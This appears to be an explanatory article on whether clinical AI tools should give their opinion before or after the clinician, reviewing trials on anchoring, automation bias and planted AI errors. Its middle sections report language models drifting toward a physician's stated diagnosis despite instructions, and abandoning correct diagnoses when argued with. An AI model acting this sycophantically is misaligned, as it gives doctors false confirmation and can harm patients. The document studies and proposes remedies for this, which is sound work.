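# AI as a first or a second opinion in clinical decisions

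## What first and second opinions are, and where AI enters a decision

Software that suggests a diagnosis is now an ordinary part of medicine. It marks suspicious areas on scans, lists possible conditions from a written history, and in a few settings decides cases that no clinician reviews. Most discussion of these artificial intelligence (AI) tools concerns their accuracy, but their timing also matters. A clinician may see the output before or after forming a view, or the output may replace the clinician's view, and the same output may lead to different decisions in each case.

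Suppose a 72-year-old man with long-standing heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The most likely explanation is that his heart failure has worsened. A rarer and more dangerous one is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, which requires separate tests.

When AI gives the first opinion, it processes the triage notes before the doctor sees a patient, and she opens his record to a ranked list with worsening heart failure at the top. She examines him with that list in mind. His swollen ankles fit heart failure, so she orders the blood test for it and leaves a blood clot, fourth on the list, for later. When AI gives the second opinion, she examines him first and writes down her own possible diagnoses, including the clot, before she opens the AI's list. The list can still add something she forgot, but it can't have influenced what she wrote.

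Reading the AI's list second also carries a risk. Suppose she settles on heart failure only, then opens the list and finds the clot at the top. Because she has already made up her mind, she may dismiss it. If she had read the list first, she might have ordered the scan.

The first version has a real counterpart, with a nurse's note in place of an AI. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure in the "visit reason", which is recorded before the physician sees the patient. After adjustment for other differences, physicians tested 8.8% of those patients for a blood clot, compared with 13.4% of the rest, and ordered the tests about 15 minutes later. Yet nearly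 the same share of each group was found to have a clot within 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%), so the mention of heart failure apparently did not help predict who had one. The study was observational, and Ly and colleagues could not rule out that patients whose visit reason mentioned heart failure had also told the physician it was their heart again.

### What a second opinion is for

*Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* defines a second opinion as an independent assessment by a physician in addition to an initial diagnosis. It traces the formal practice to the United States in the early 1970s, when several health insurers began to require second opinions before certain operations because surgery rates were excessive and varied by region.

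The case for a second opinion rests on how often competent people disagree with each other and with themselves. Benbassat (2019), in *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities*, cites J. Yerushalmy, who reported in the 1950s that a competent radiologist misses as many as 32% of the lesions on a single reading of a chest X-ray and contradicts himself on about a fifth of the X-rays he reads twice. Yerushalmy's remedy was to have two people read each film. In studies from 2015 to 2018 that Benbassat collected, pairs of expert readers still disagreed on 22–57% of imaging studies. Disagreement does not show who was right, and Benbassat notes that surveys of second opinions generally lack a gold standard against which to check them. In an Israeli survey, 56% of patients who had sought a second opinion reported that it differed from the first, and 91% of these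 preferred the second.

How much a second reader adds depends on how independent their judgment is from the first reader's. Suppose two readers each miss one cancer in five. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one cancer in 25. If the second reader always follows the first, both will miss one in five, the same as one reader alone.

Joann Elmore and colleagues tested whether pathologists can still read a biopsy independently after seeing an earlier diagnosis. As Healio (2022) reported, 149 pathologists first interpreted skin biopsies from 90 patients without an earlier diagnosis. More than a year later, they received the same images with a diagnosis from another experienced specialist attached. Their readings shifted towards the attached diagnosis, whether it was more or less severe than their own, and some moved away from answers that had been correct. According to Medical Xpress'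 *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the findings were similar among pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Most participants preferred to have the earlier diagnosis, but Elmore and colleagues recommended withholding it whenever the aim is an independent reading.

### The positions an AI can take

An AI can stand in at least seven places relative to the clinician.

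- First opinion, or AI-first: the clinician or patient sees the AI's assessment before forming or recording their own. At Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, an AI agent takes the history and sends physicians a summary with preliminary diagnoses, as Nguyen (2026) describes in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*.
- Concurrent advice: the output appears while the clinician is still examining the case. Detection software for colonoscopy, one of the tools in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), flags possible growths in real time during the procedure.
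- Second opinion, or AI-second: the clinician records an assessment, then sees the AI's and may revise. One group of physicians worked this way with a customised version of GPT-4 in Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026).
- Critic: the AI comments on the clinician's own reasoning or plan. The system that Everett and colleagues built also set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis the physician had proposed.
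- Extra reader: the AI's reading counts alongside those of human readers. Breast screening suits this position, since programmes with double reading already have two people assess each mammogram and an AI can add a third assessment or replace one of the two.
- Triage: the output decides who sees a human, or how soon. In some stroke centres, software detects a blocked large vessel on a CT scan and alerts the team.
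- Autonomous AI: people act on the output although no clinician has reviewed that case, as with a system that screens people with diabetes for retinal disease.

The line between autonomous AI and AI as a first opinion is not sharp. Dai and Singh (2024) explain in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* that patients who test negative with the retinal device IDx-DR are not referred to an eye specialist, while those who test positive are. The device is therefore autonomous when the result is negative and gives a first opinion when it is positive. A specialist can correct a false positive, but nobody in that pathway is in a position to catch a false negative.

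An opinion's position also doesn't always hold in practice. A doctor who opens a "second opinion" before writing anything down has made it a first opinion. The terms vary too. In a framework summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol use "AI-first" for a way of dividing the work. The AI might prepare the clinical background from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the images, so the radiologist may never see a diagnosis from the AI.

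### Two kinds of tool

Most of the 950 AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by June 2024 were classifiers, according to Dai and Singh. An image classifier typically computes a score for each image and flags those above a threshold, called its operating point. It returns the same score each time it is given the same image. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and the sensible setting depends on where the AI enters the decision. An AI that selects which cases clinicians see needs a low threshold because nobody looks at the cases it doesn't flag, while one that acts as an extra reader after two radiologists can use a higher threshold.

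Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, answer free-form questions. They have no threshold to set, and their answers can change from one run to the next. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, the system gave different diagnoses to different physicians who had entered the same written case. An LLM also processes whatever the clinician types, including the clinician's own opinion. LLMs tend to agree with views their users have stated, which is known as sycophancy. The model in that trial sometimes shifted towards the physician's answer even when instructed to disregard it. A classifier that receives only the image cannot be influenced in this way. Using an LLM second therefore protects the clinician's independence, but the clinician's answer may influence the model's unless the software keeps it out of the model's input.

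The two kinds of tool also differ in how hard they are to check. Sánchez suggests that a clinician can inspect a flagged patch of an image with little effort, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

### Terms for reliance and bias

Anchoring is the tendency for the first judgment a person sees to influence their later judgments of the same case. Even an irrelevant anchor can have this effect. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that random numbers can shift people's estimates because people adjust too little from their starting point. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. Anchoring depends on the order of the judgments and automation bias on their source, so it matters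 whether the AI goes first or second. When the AI goes first, both biases favour its answer. When the clinician commits to an answer first, anchoring favours that answer, while automation bias favours the AI's. Which order produces fewer errors will depend on the strength of each bias and on whether the clinician or the AI was right more often to begin with.

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, so applying them to a case requires knowing the true diagnosis. The biases are possible causes of these outcomes. In an interview with Radiology Today, Rajpurkar said that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and at other times discount its valid findings, a tendency he calls automation neglect.

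### Terms for accuracy

The Epic Sepsis Model's poor results illustrate the statistical terms. The model alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation that found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Together, these percentages imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, which gives the following counts.

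| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 22 of 66. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 775 of 934. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 22 of 181, so roughly seven in eight alerts were false. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures, because a tool that never raised an alert would have classified 934 of the 1,000 patients correctly, compared with the model's 797.

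Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 66 of them along with 136 patients without sepsis, and its positive predictive value would rise to 33%. The same alert is therefore more likely to be correct when a doctor consults the AI about a patient who already worries her than when the AI runs on every patient, because disease is more common among the patients doctors worry about.

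Researchers test for non-inferiority when a new method only has to be about as good as the old one, perhaps because it saves labour. They decide in advance the largest loss they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. For example, human readers might find 80 of every 100 cancers, and the researchers might accept a new method that finds up to 5 fewer. If the trial's confidence interval runs from 3 fewer cancers to 4 more, the new method is non-inferior. An interval from 8 fewer to 9 more would not show non-inferiority, even though the average difference is the same in both cases, half a cancer per 100 in the new method's favour.

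### The disagreement over who goes first

Many clinicians want to form their own judgment before they see an AI's. Nguyen argues that a doctor begins to take ownership of a case in the first, awkward attempt to explain it, and that trainees who always start from an AI's list will become good at editing but never learn to reason from scratch. He calls this "never-skilling". On this view, an AI should challenge a judgment the doctor has already made. In a 2022 survey of 252 Australian eye specialists, cited by Dai and Singh, respondents strongly preferred using AI after the consultation rather than before it, partly because they feared that disease would be missed. The American Medical Association argues more broadly that physicians must stay involved, whether the AI comes first or second. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that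 performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla take the opposite position in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who can overrule it will on balance make the results worse, because people override good advice as well as bad. They expect AI alone to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030. According to epocrates, they exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, according to *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026), which also reports that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI venture, and that Vinod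 Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Both camps expect clinicians who rely on AI to lose skill or never gain it. Nguyen treats this as a reason to keep the human first, while the JAMA paper gives it as a reason to expect the gap between clinicians and AI to widen. Both camps also have little faith in the easiest arrangement to set up, in which a doctor reads the AI's answer and signs it off. They disagree mostly about whether the AI is the better diagnostician for the task at hand, with real patients and the information available in a clinic.

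Dai and Singh doubt that one order suits every patient. In their mathematical model, a specialist anchors on whichever result comes first. Letting the AI go first does not necessarily increase missed diagnoses, because an accurate AI can anchor a mistaken specialist on the right answer. Putting the AI second reduces misses but can add false alarms. In their model, it is best to use the AI first for low-risk patients, second for high-risk ones, and not at all for some patients in between, even though uncertainty is greatest there and more information ought to help most. That last result comes from the anchoring they assume, and only experiments can show how strongly real clinicians anchor.

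## What changes when the AI speaks before or after the clinician

A few experiments have tested whether the order of the two opinions matters. In the most direct trial, Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to read a language model's assessment of a case before or after giving their own.

Seventy physicians licensed in the United States took part, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in residency. Each joined a one-hour online session in December 2024 or January 2025 and worked through up to six vignettes. The vignettes describe real patients and are unpublished, so they should not have been in the model's training data. For each vignette, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps.

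The AI was GPT-4 with a detailed system prompt (a set of standing instructions). It returned five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the physicians were required to give, because the researchers wanted to broaden the physicians' thinking.

Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the vignette into the system, read its output, and then wrote their answers. Those in the AI-second group first wrote their answers on their own, using ordinary references such as UpToDate, PubMed or Google. They then pasted both the vignette and their answers into the system, read its assessment, and revised or kept their answers.

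The system could also combine the two views in a table that marked each diagnosis as the physician's, the AI's or both, along with a short critique. The AI-second group got this synthesis automatically, though the system omitted it in 10% of cases. It was optional for the AI-first group. The groups therefore differed in more than the order of opinions. Physicians who answered before the AI usually received a critique of their own reasoning, while those who read the AI's answer first might never have asked for one.

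Physicians who did not know where an answer came from graded it out of 19 points.

| Condition | Answers graded | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 146 first answers from the AI-second group | 75% |
| AI-second | The same group's final answers | 82% |
| AI-first | 108 answers from the AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 of the AI's own answers | 87% |

The AI-first group scored 9.9 percentage points above the conventional-resources baseline (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), and the AI-second group scored 6.8 points above it (4.0 to 9.6). The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

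The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, where the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16; p = 0.026). Both groups did about equally well at setting out evidence. The final diagnosis and next steps account for only 4 of the 19 points, so the gap is about a third of a point per case, but they are the part of the answer that would decide what happens to a patient.

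### Weaknesses in the comparison

The 75% baseline comes from the answers that the AI-second physicians gave before they consulted the AI, not from a third group. For the AI-second group, the comparison is therefore a before-and-after one on the same cases, which removes differences between physicians. But it can't separate the AI's effect from anything else that happened in between, including the benefit of looking at the case again, because no group reconsidered its answers without an AI.

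The AI-first physicians never answered unaided, so their baseline comes from other physicians' answers, and there is no way to check that the two groups were equally good to begin with. The mix of hospitals also differed. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston supplied 15 of the 27 physicians in the AI-first group and 15 of the 43 in the AI-second group. Somewhat reassuringly, physicians using conventional resources had a median score of 74% in an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) that used the same vignettes and scoring.

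Everett and colleagues randomized whole sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, but their main statistical model allowed only for differences between physicians and between vignettes, not between sessions. They also planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it had little chance of confirming a 3-point one. The overall result is therefore poor evidence that the two orders are equivalent. However, the confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 in favour of AI-first, so a large overall advantage for answering before the AI looks unlikely on these vignettes.

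The 8.9-point result is less reliable than its p-value suggests. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers used a t-test that treated cases as independent even though each physician contributed about four. A physician who is good at choosing next steps would therefore count as several separate pieces of evidence for whichever order she was in.

The published paper also contains two numerical discrepancies. The AI's own score is 90% in the abstract but 87% in the results section. The 90% is probably the median, reported elsewhere in the paper as 89.5%, whereas the scores beside it in the abstract are means. The paper also reports that after the AI's advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These add up to 147 cases, but the group completed 146. Both discrepancies were already in the preprint by Everett,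 Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*.

On these cases, AI advice that came second helped about four times as often as it hurt. The 52 improvements add up to 102 points, and the 12 declines, all but one by a single point, add up to 13. The net gain is 89 points out of a possible 584, or about 15%, close to the 14.9% that the paper reports.

Cases took slightly longer when the AI went second, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six physicians in the AI-second group had not followed the instructions, and excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant. Some of the six had pasted in only the vignette and left out their own answers, which gave the model less to copy.

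### When the model receives the doctor's answer

Everett and colleagues suspected that physicians who read the AI's list first would anchor on it, but did not measure this. They did examine the model's shift towards the physician's answer.

The researcher running the sessions noticed that the model's output often resembled what the physician had typed, although the system prompt instructed the model to complete its own analysis first. After the trial, the team therefore took 29 AI-second and 29 AI-first cases from the same two vignettes and compared the model's supposedly independent list with the initial diagnoses of AI-second physicians. The team used another model, GPT-4o, to judge overlap, which counted as complete if all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in the same or equivalent words.

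Complete overlap between the model's diagnoses and the physician's occurred in 3% of cases (1 of 29) when the model had not received the physician's answer, and in 48% (14 of 29) when it had. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%. If the model's list of five includes all three of the physician's diagnoses, it has room for only two she hadn't considered.

Two vignettes make a small sample, but a larger analysis found the same effect. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the trial's vignettes again, with and without the physicians' original answers. The model's list included at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 79.4% of runs with those answers, compared with 8.3% without them.

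Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, which they trace to how developers train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters tend to favour agreement and flattery, so training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

Lopez and colleagues think ordinary sycophancy is easier to notice than what they call "content steering", in which a doctor's own diagnoses reappear under a heading that presents them as the model's analysis. If a chatbot tells a doctor that she is right, she can at least see that it is agreeing with her. With content steering, she may mistake her own diagnoses for confirmation. Lopez and colleagues measure the effect by comparing the model's output with what it produces when given only the case.

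The amount of harm depends on whether the doctor is right. Lopez and colleagues tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model received the case alone, then with an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, and then with a flawed version of the list that omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended next steps an inexperienced doctor might choose. The instructions again told the model not to mimic the clinician.

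GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often after seeing the flawed list than it did with the case alone. The average drop across all 21 configurations was 5.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro showed almost none. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points with step-by-step reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. The weakness therefore varies in severity between language models, and Everett and colleagues' trial used an older model.

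The expert's list improved every configuration, by 20.4 points on average. Some of that is just copying, since the answer was on the list.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched in 97% of runs. When it had the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, it switched in 100%. A doctor who persuades a model like this learns almost nothing about whether she is right, because it switches almost every time whether she is right or wrong.

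With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 changed its answer in only 6–7% of runs when given a wrong argument, but in only 26–28% when given a correct one. Its agreement is therefore more informative, but its mistakes are also harder to correct.

An AI that has seen the doctor's answer therefore no longer gives an independent second opinion. It is least likely to catch what she missed if it starts from a list that also leaves it out. The doctor may also end up more confident in her mistake than if she had asked nobody.

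### Keeping the model blind to the answer

Instructions did not reliably keep the model independent in either study. Withholding the doctor's answer from the model is a firmer remedy. The software can send the model only the case, store the output, and display it once the doctor has recorded her own assessment. A separate step can then compare the two.

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend obtaining the AI's list before typing in any human reasoning. But if the doctor reads the list right away, she may anchor on it. Running the model first and showing its answer only after the doctor has recorded her own reasoning keeps the model from conforming to her and keeps her from anchoring on the model. Everett and colleagues' AI-second workflow would have needed only a small change to do this.

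Lopez and colleagues warn that a model may drift towards the doctor's view when it combines the two assessments, even if they were independent at the start. That seems a fair concern about the synthesis step but a weaker objection to blinding itself, because in their experiments the model already had the clinician's answer in its input when it produced its "independent" analysis. If the model's own answer were stored, the doctor could at least reread it and see where the synthesis had departed from it.

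Blinding may also remove useful information, because the model needs the findings from the doctor's examination. In principle she can supply them without her conclusion, but clinical notes often mix the two. If the triage note already mentions heart failure, as in the visits that Ly and colleagues studied, an AI that processes the note receives the same anchor as the physician.

When the model must be given the clinician's opinion, how she presents it matters. Lopez and colleagues tested three models with an added statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to the flawed list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 regained part of it, according to the researchers' statistical test. All three kept the benefit of the expert's list.

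Running the same request 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs also helped. Reviewers had judged some of the clinician's suggestions potentially fatal, and the models repeated 32.1% of these without the filter and 5.3% with it. The filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful suggestions. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions. Lopez and colleagues did not test what doctors would have done with the models' output.

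### Radiologists and an AI that received only the image

*Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, used an image classifier as its AI, so only the clinicians could anchor on the other's opinion.

Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven of them saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the results and could then change their answers. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and used a red triangle to mark those that reached 60%. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the same images earlier. The researchers deliberately favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

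Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with them on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. Most findings are absent from most dogs, which makes agreement easy, so the findings the AI flagged are more informative. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its results from the start marked it as present in 71% of readings, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

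The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold, where a small difference in the AI's confidence determines whether the red triangle appears. In the immediate group, radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the group that answered first, the rate rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle itself seems to have influenced the radiologists, more so when they saw it from the start.

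It influenced them whether or not the AI was right. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, accuracy was as follows.

| | AI shown immediately | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, showing the AI's output immediately raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was correct and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong. At that rate, showing it immediately improves overall accuracy as long as the AI is correct more than two-thirds of the time, and this one was correct on 94% of all findings. But the differences are small compared with their margins of error, and the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. Overall accuracy was 91% in the immediate group, 90% in the other group, and 94% for the AI alone.

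Anchoring was also weaker for findings that need urgent care, where an error would matter most. The two groups marked 67% and 65% of the urgent flagged findings as present, compared with 76% and 65% of the less urgent ones. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings.

The problem in the group that answered first was that the radiologists hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The published accuracy and agreement rates imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. These radiologists called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the group that saw its results immediately. They were no slower overall, partly because they often spent little time on the AI's results.

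The physicians in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group changed their minds much more often than the radiologists. The physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps changed in more than 40% of cases, whereas the radiologists revised at most 70 of their 320 image readings. Several things could explain the difference. The language model gave reasons, and the physicians had to decide explicitly whether to revise. Adding a forgotten diagnosis to a list is also easier than admitting to a misread X-ray. And the model's answer had often shifted towards the physician's view before she read it, which may have made the rest of its advice easier to accept.

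The three studies are not entirely independent of one another, since Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of all of them.

### Advice during the consultation

With concurrent advice, there may be no single moment when either side goes first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tests an assistant that transcribes a consultation as it happens and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

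Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose answers came from GPT-4o. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases and randomly decided whether the physician would see the assistant in each consultation. At the end of each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, 74.6% of consultations with the assistant ended with a correct diagnosis among the three, compared with 62.3% without it. The gain was 12.3 points, with a wide confidence interval of 2.7 to 22.6. For the physician's first choice alone, the gain was 9.2 points and not statistically significant. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The physicians working without it could not look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably smaller.

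The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of consultations where nobody could see it, to estimate how often physicians would have made the AI's mistake anyway. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians submitted the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the AI and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference might be over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Without the background runs, all 55.8% might have looked like over-reliance. Other trials have measured over-reliance more directly by planting errors in the AI's advice, and researchers are now testing remedies, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

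Correct suggestions had about as much influence as wrong ones. In Cusacovich and colleagues' unadjusted counts, when the leading suggestion was correct, physicians who saw it put that diagnosis first in 82% of consultations, compared with 64% for physicians who did not see it. As with the radiologists, seeing the AI's answer drew clinicians towards it whether it was right or wrong, and the overall benefit arose because the AI was right more often than wrong.

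The assistant also had only the conversation to work from. A physician who suspects heart failure will ask about swollen ankles, and the assistant's list will reflect the answers she gets. Its suggested questions then influence what she asks next. An early mistake by either could therefore shape the evidence both use, which can't happen with a finished vignette or an X-ray. The experiment did not separate these effects, and it compared concurrent advice with no advice, not with advice before or after the consultation.

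The benefit was concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points. In the easiest quarter, physicians did 7.7 points worse with it. Part of this pattern may be an artefact of how difficulty was defined. A case counted as hard if physicians without the assistant had done badly on it, so some cases could count as hard because those physicians were unlucky, which would make the assistant look better, and others as easy because they were lucky, which would make it look worse.

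## How clinicians come to accept wrong AI advice, and what reduces it

When AI advice is wrong, a clinician can make a commission error by adopting an incorrect suggestion, or an omission error by missing something because the AI did not flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces both terms to a paper from 2000, before current medical AI.

### From advice to error

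Suppose the man with heart failure who arrives short of breath does have a blood clot in his lung, but the AI's list leaves it out. With heart failure at the top of the list, the doctor asks about his weight and his tablets. She does not ask whether his calf hurts or whether he has been on a long flight, because nothing has made her think of a clot. The list has narrowed her search for evidence before she has decided whether to accept the advice.

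She could check the list by working through the case from scratch, but that would take about as long as working without the AI. If the AI is right 19 times out of 20, 19 of every 20 checks will change nothing, so a busy doctor has good reason to skip them. Much of the research on automation bias concerns people doing several tasks at once. Rosbach and colleagues note that it also occurs when people have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of checking an output may itself be a cause.

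So she treats him for heart failure and sends him to a ward. She makes a commission error by adopting the leading diagnosis, and an omission error by failing to look for a clot because the list does not mention one. The two errors often occur together with lists of diagnoses, but they are easier to separate with image software. A radiologist makes a commission error if she orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it, and an omission error if she passes over an unmarked cancer that she would have found without the software.

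Omission errors are hard to notice because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. How they looked at the images changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can be as harmful as a false one.

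Part of the reason clinicians accept wrong AI advice has little to do with AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Elmore's pathologists likewise shifted towards a human colleague's diagnosis. Warning clinicians about the failings of AI may therefore not address the part of the problem that comes from how people take advice in general.

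### Experiments with planted errors

In ordinary practice, it is hard to know whether the advice a clinician followed was wrong, so researchers plant errors. To study commission errors, they replace a correct suggestion with a plausible wrong one. To study omission errors, they remove a correct finding from the output or select cases that the AI missed.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose clinicians are right in 75% of cases when they work alone, 85% with correct advice and 70% with wrong advice. An experiment that compares wrong advice with correct advice will show a gap of 15 points, although wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 5 points compared with working alone. The other 10 points are the benefit of correct advice.

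*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial comparing wrong advice with correct advice, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

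Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages appear to cover all six vignettes, although the AI's recommendations contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the vignettes with errors was about 23 points. But physicians who spotted one error may have become wary of the AI's correct recommendations too, in which case part of the loss would be due to under-reliance.

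The 14-point gap does not measure harm either, because no group worked without AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap would also grow if correct advice became more helpful. Most of the gap would be the benefit of good advice if the physicians would have scored about 75% unaided, like those using conventional resources in Everett and colleagues' trial, but all of it would be harm if they would have scored 85%. The trial does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect physicians from its errors.

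An earlier experiment with radiologists found much larger differences. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine the patient's next step. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

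According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms correctly about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five people, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

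Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the mammograms unaided, so the same problem of interpretation arises. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than in systems used clinically, and that the radiologists' decisions did not affect patients. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The experiment is good evidence that experienced people can follow bad advice, but the drop in accuracy could be much smaller in a real screening programme.

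### Wrong advice compared with none

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

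Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. About half of the clinicians saw the models' predictions without any explanation. Among them, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) compared with no AI, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5), a loss about four times as large as the standard model's gain.

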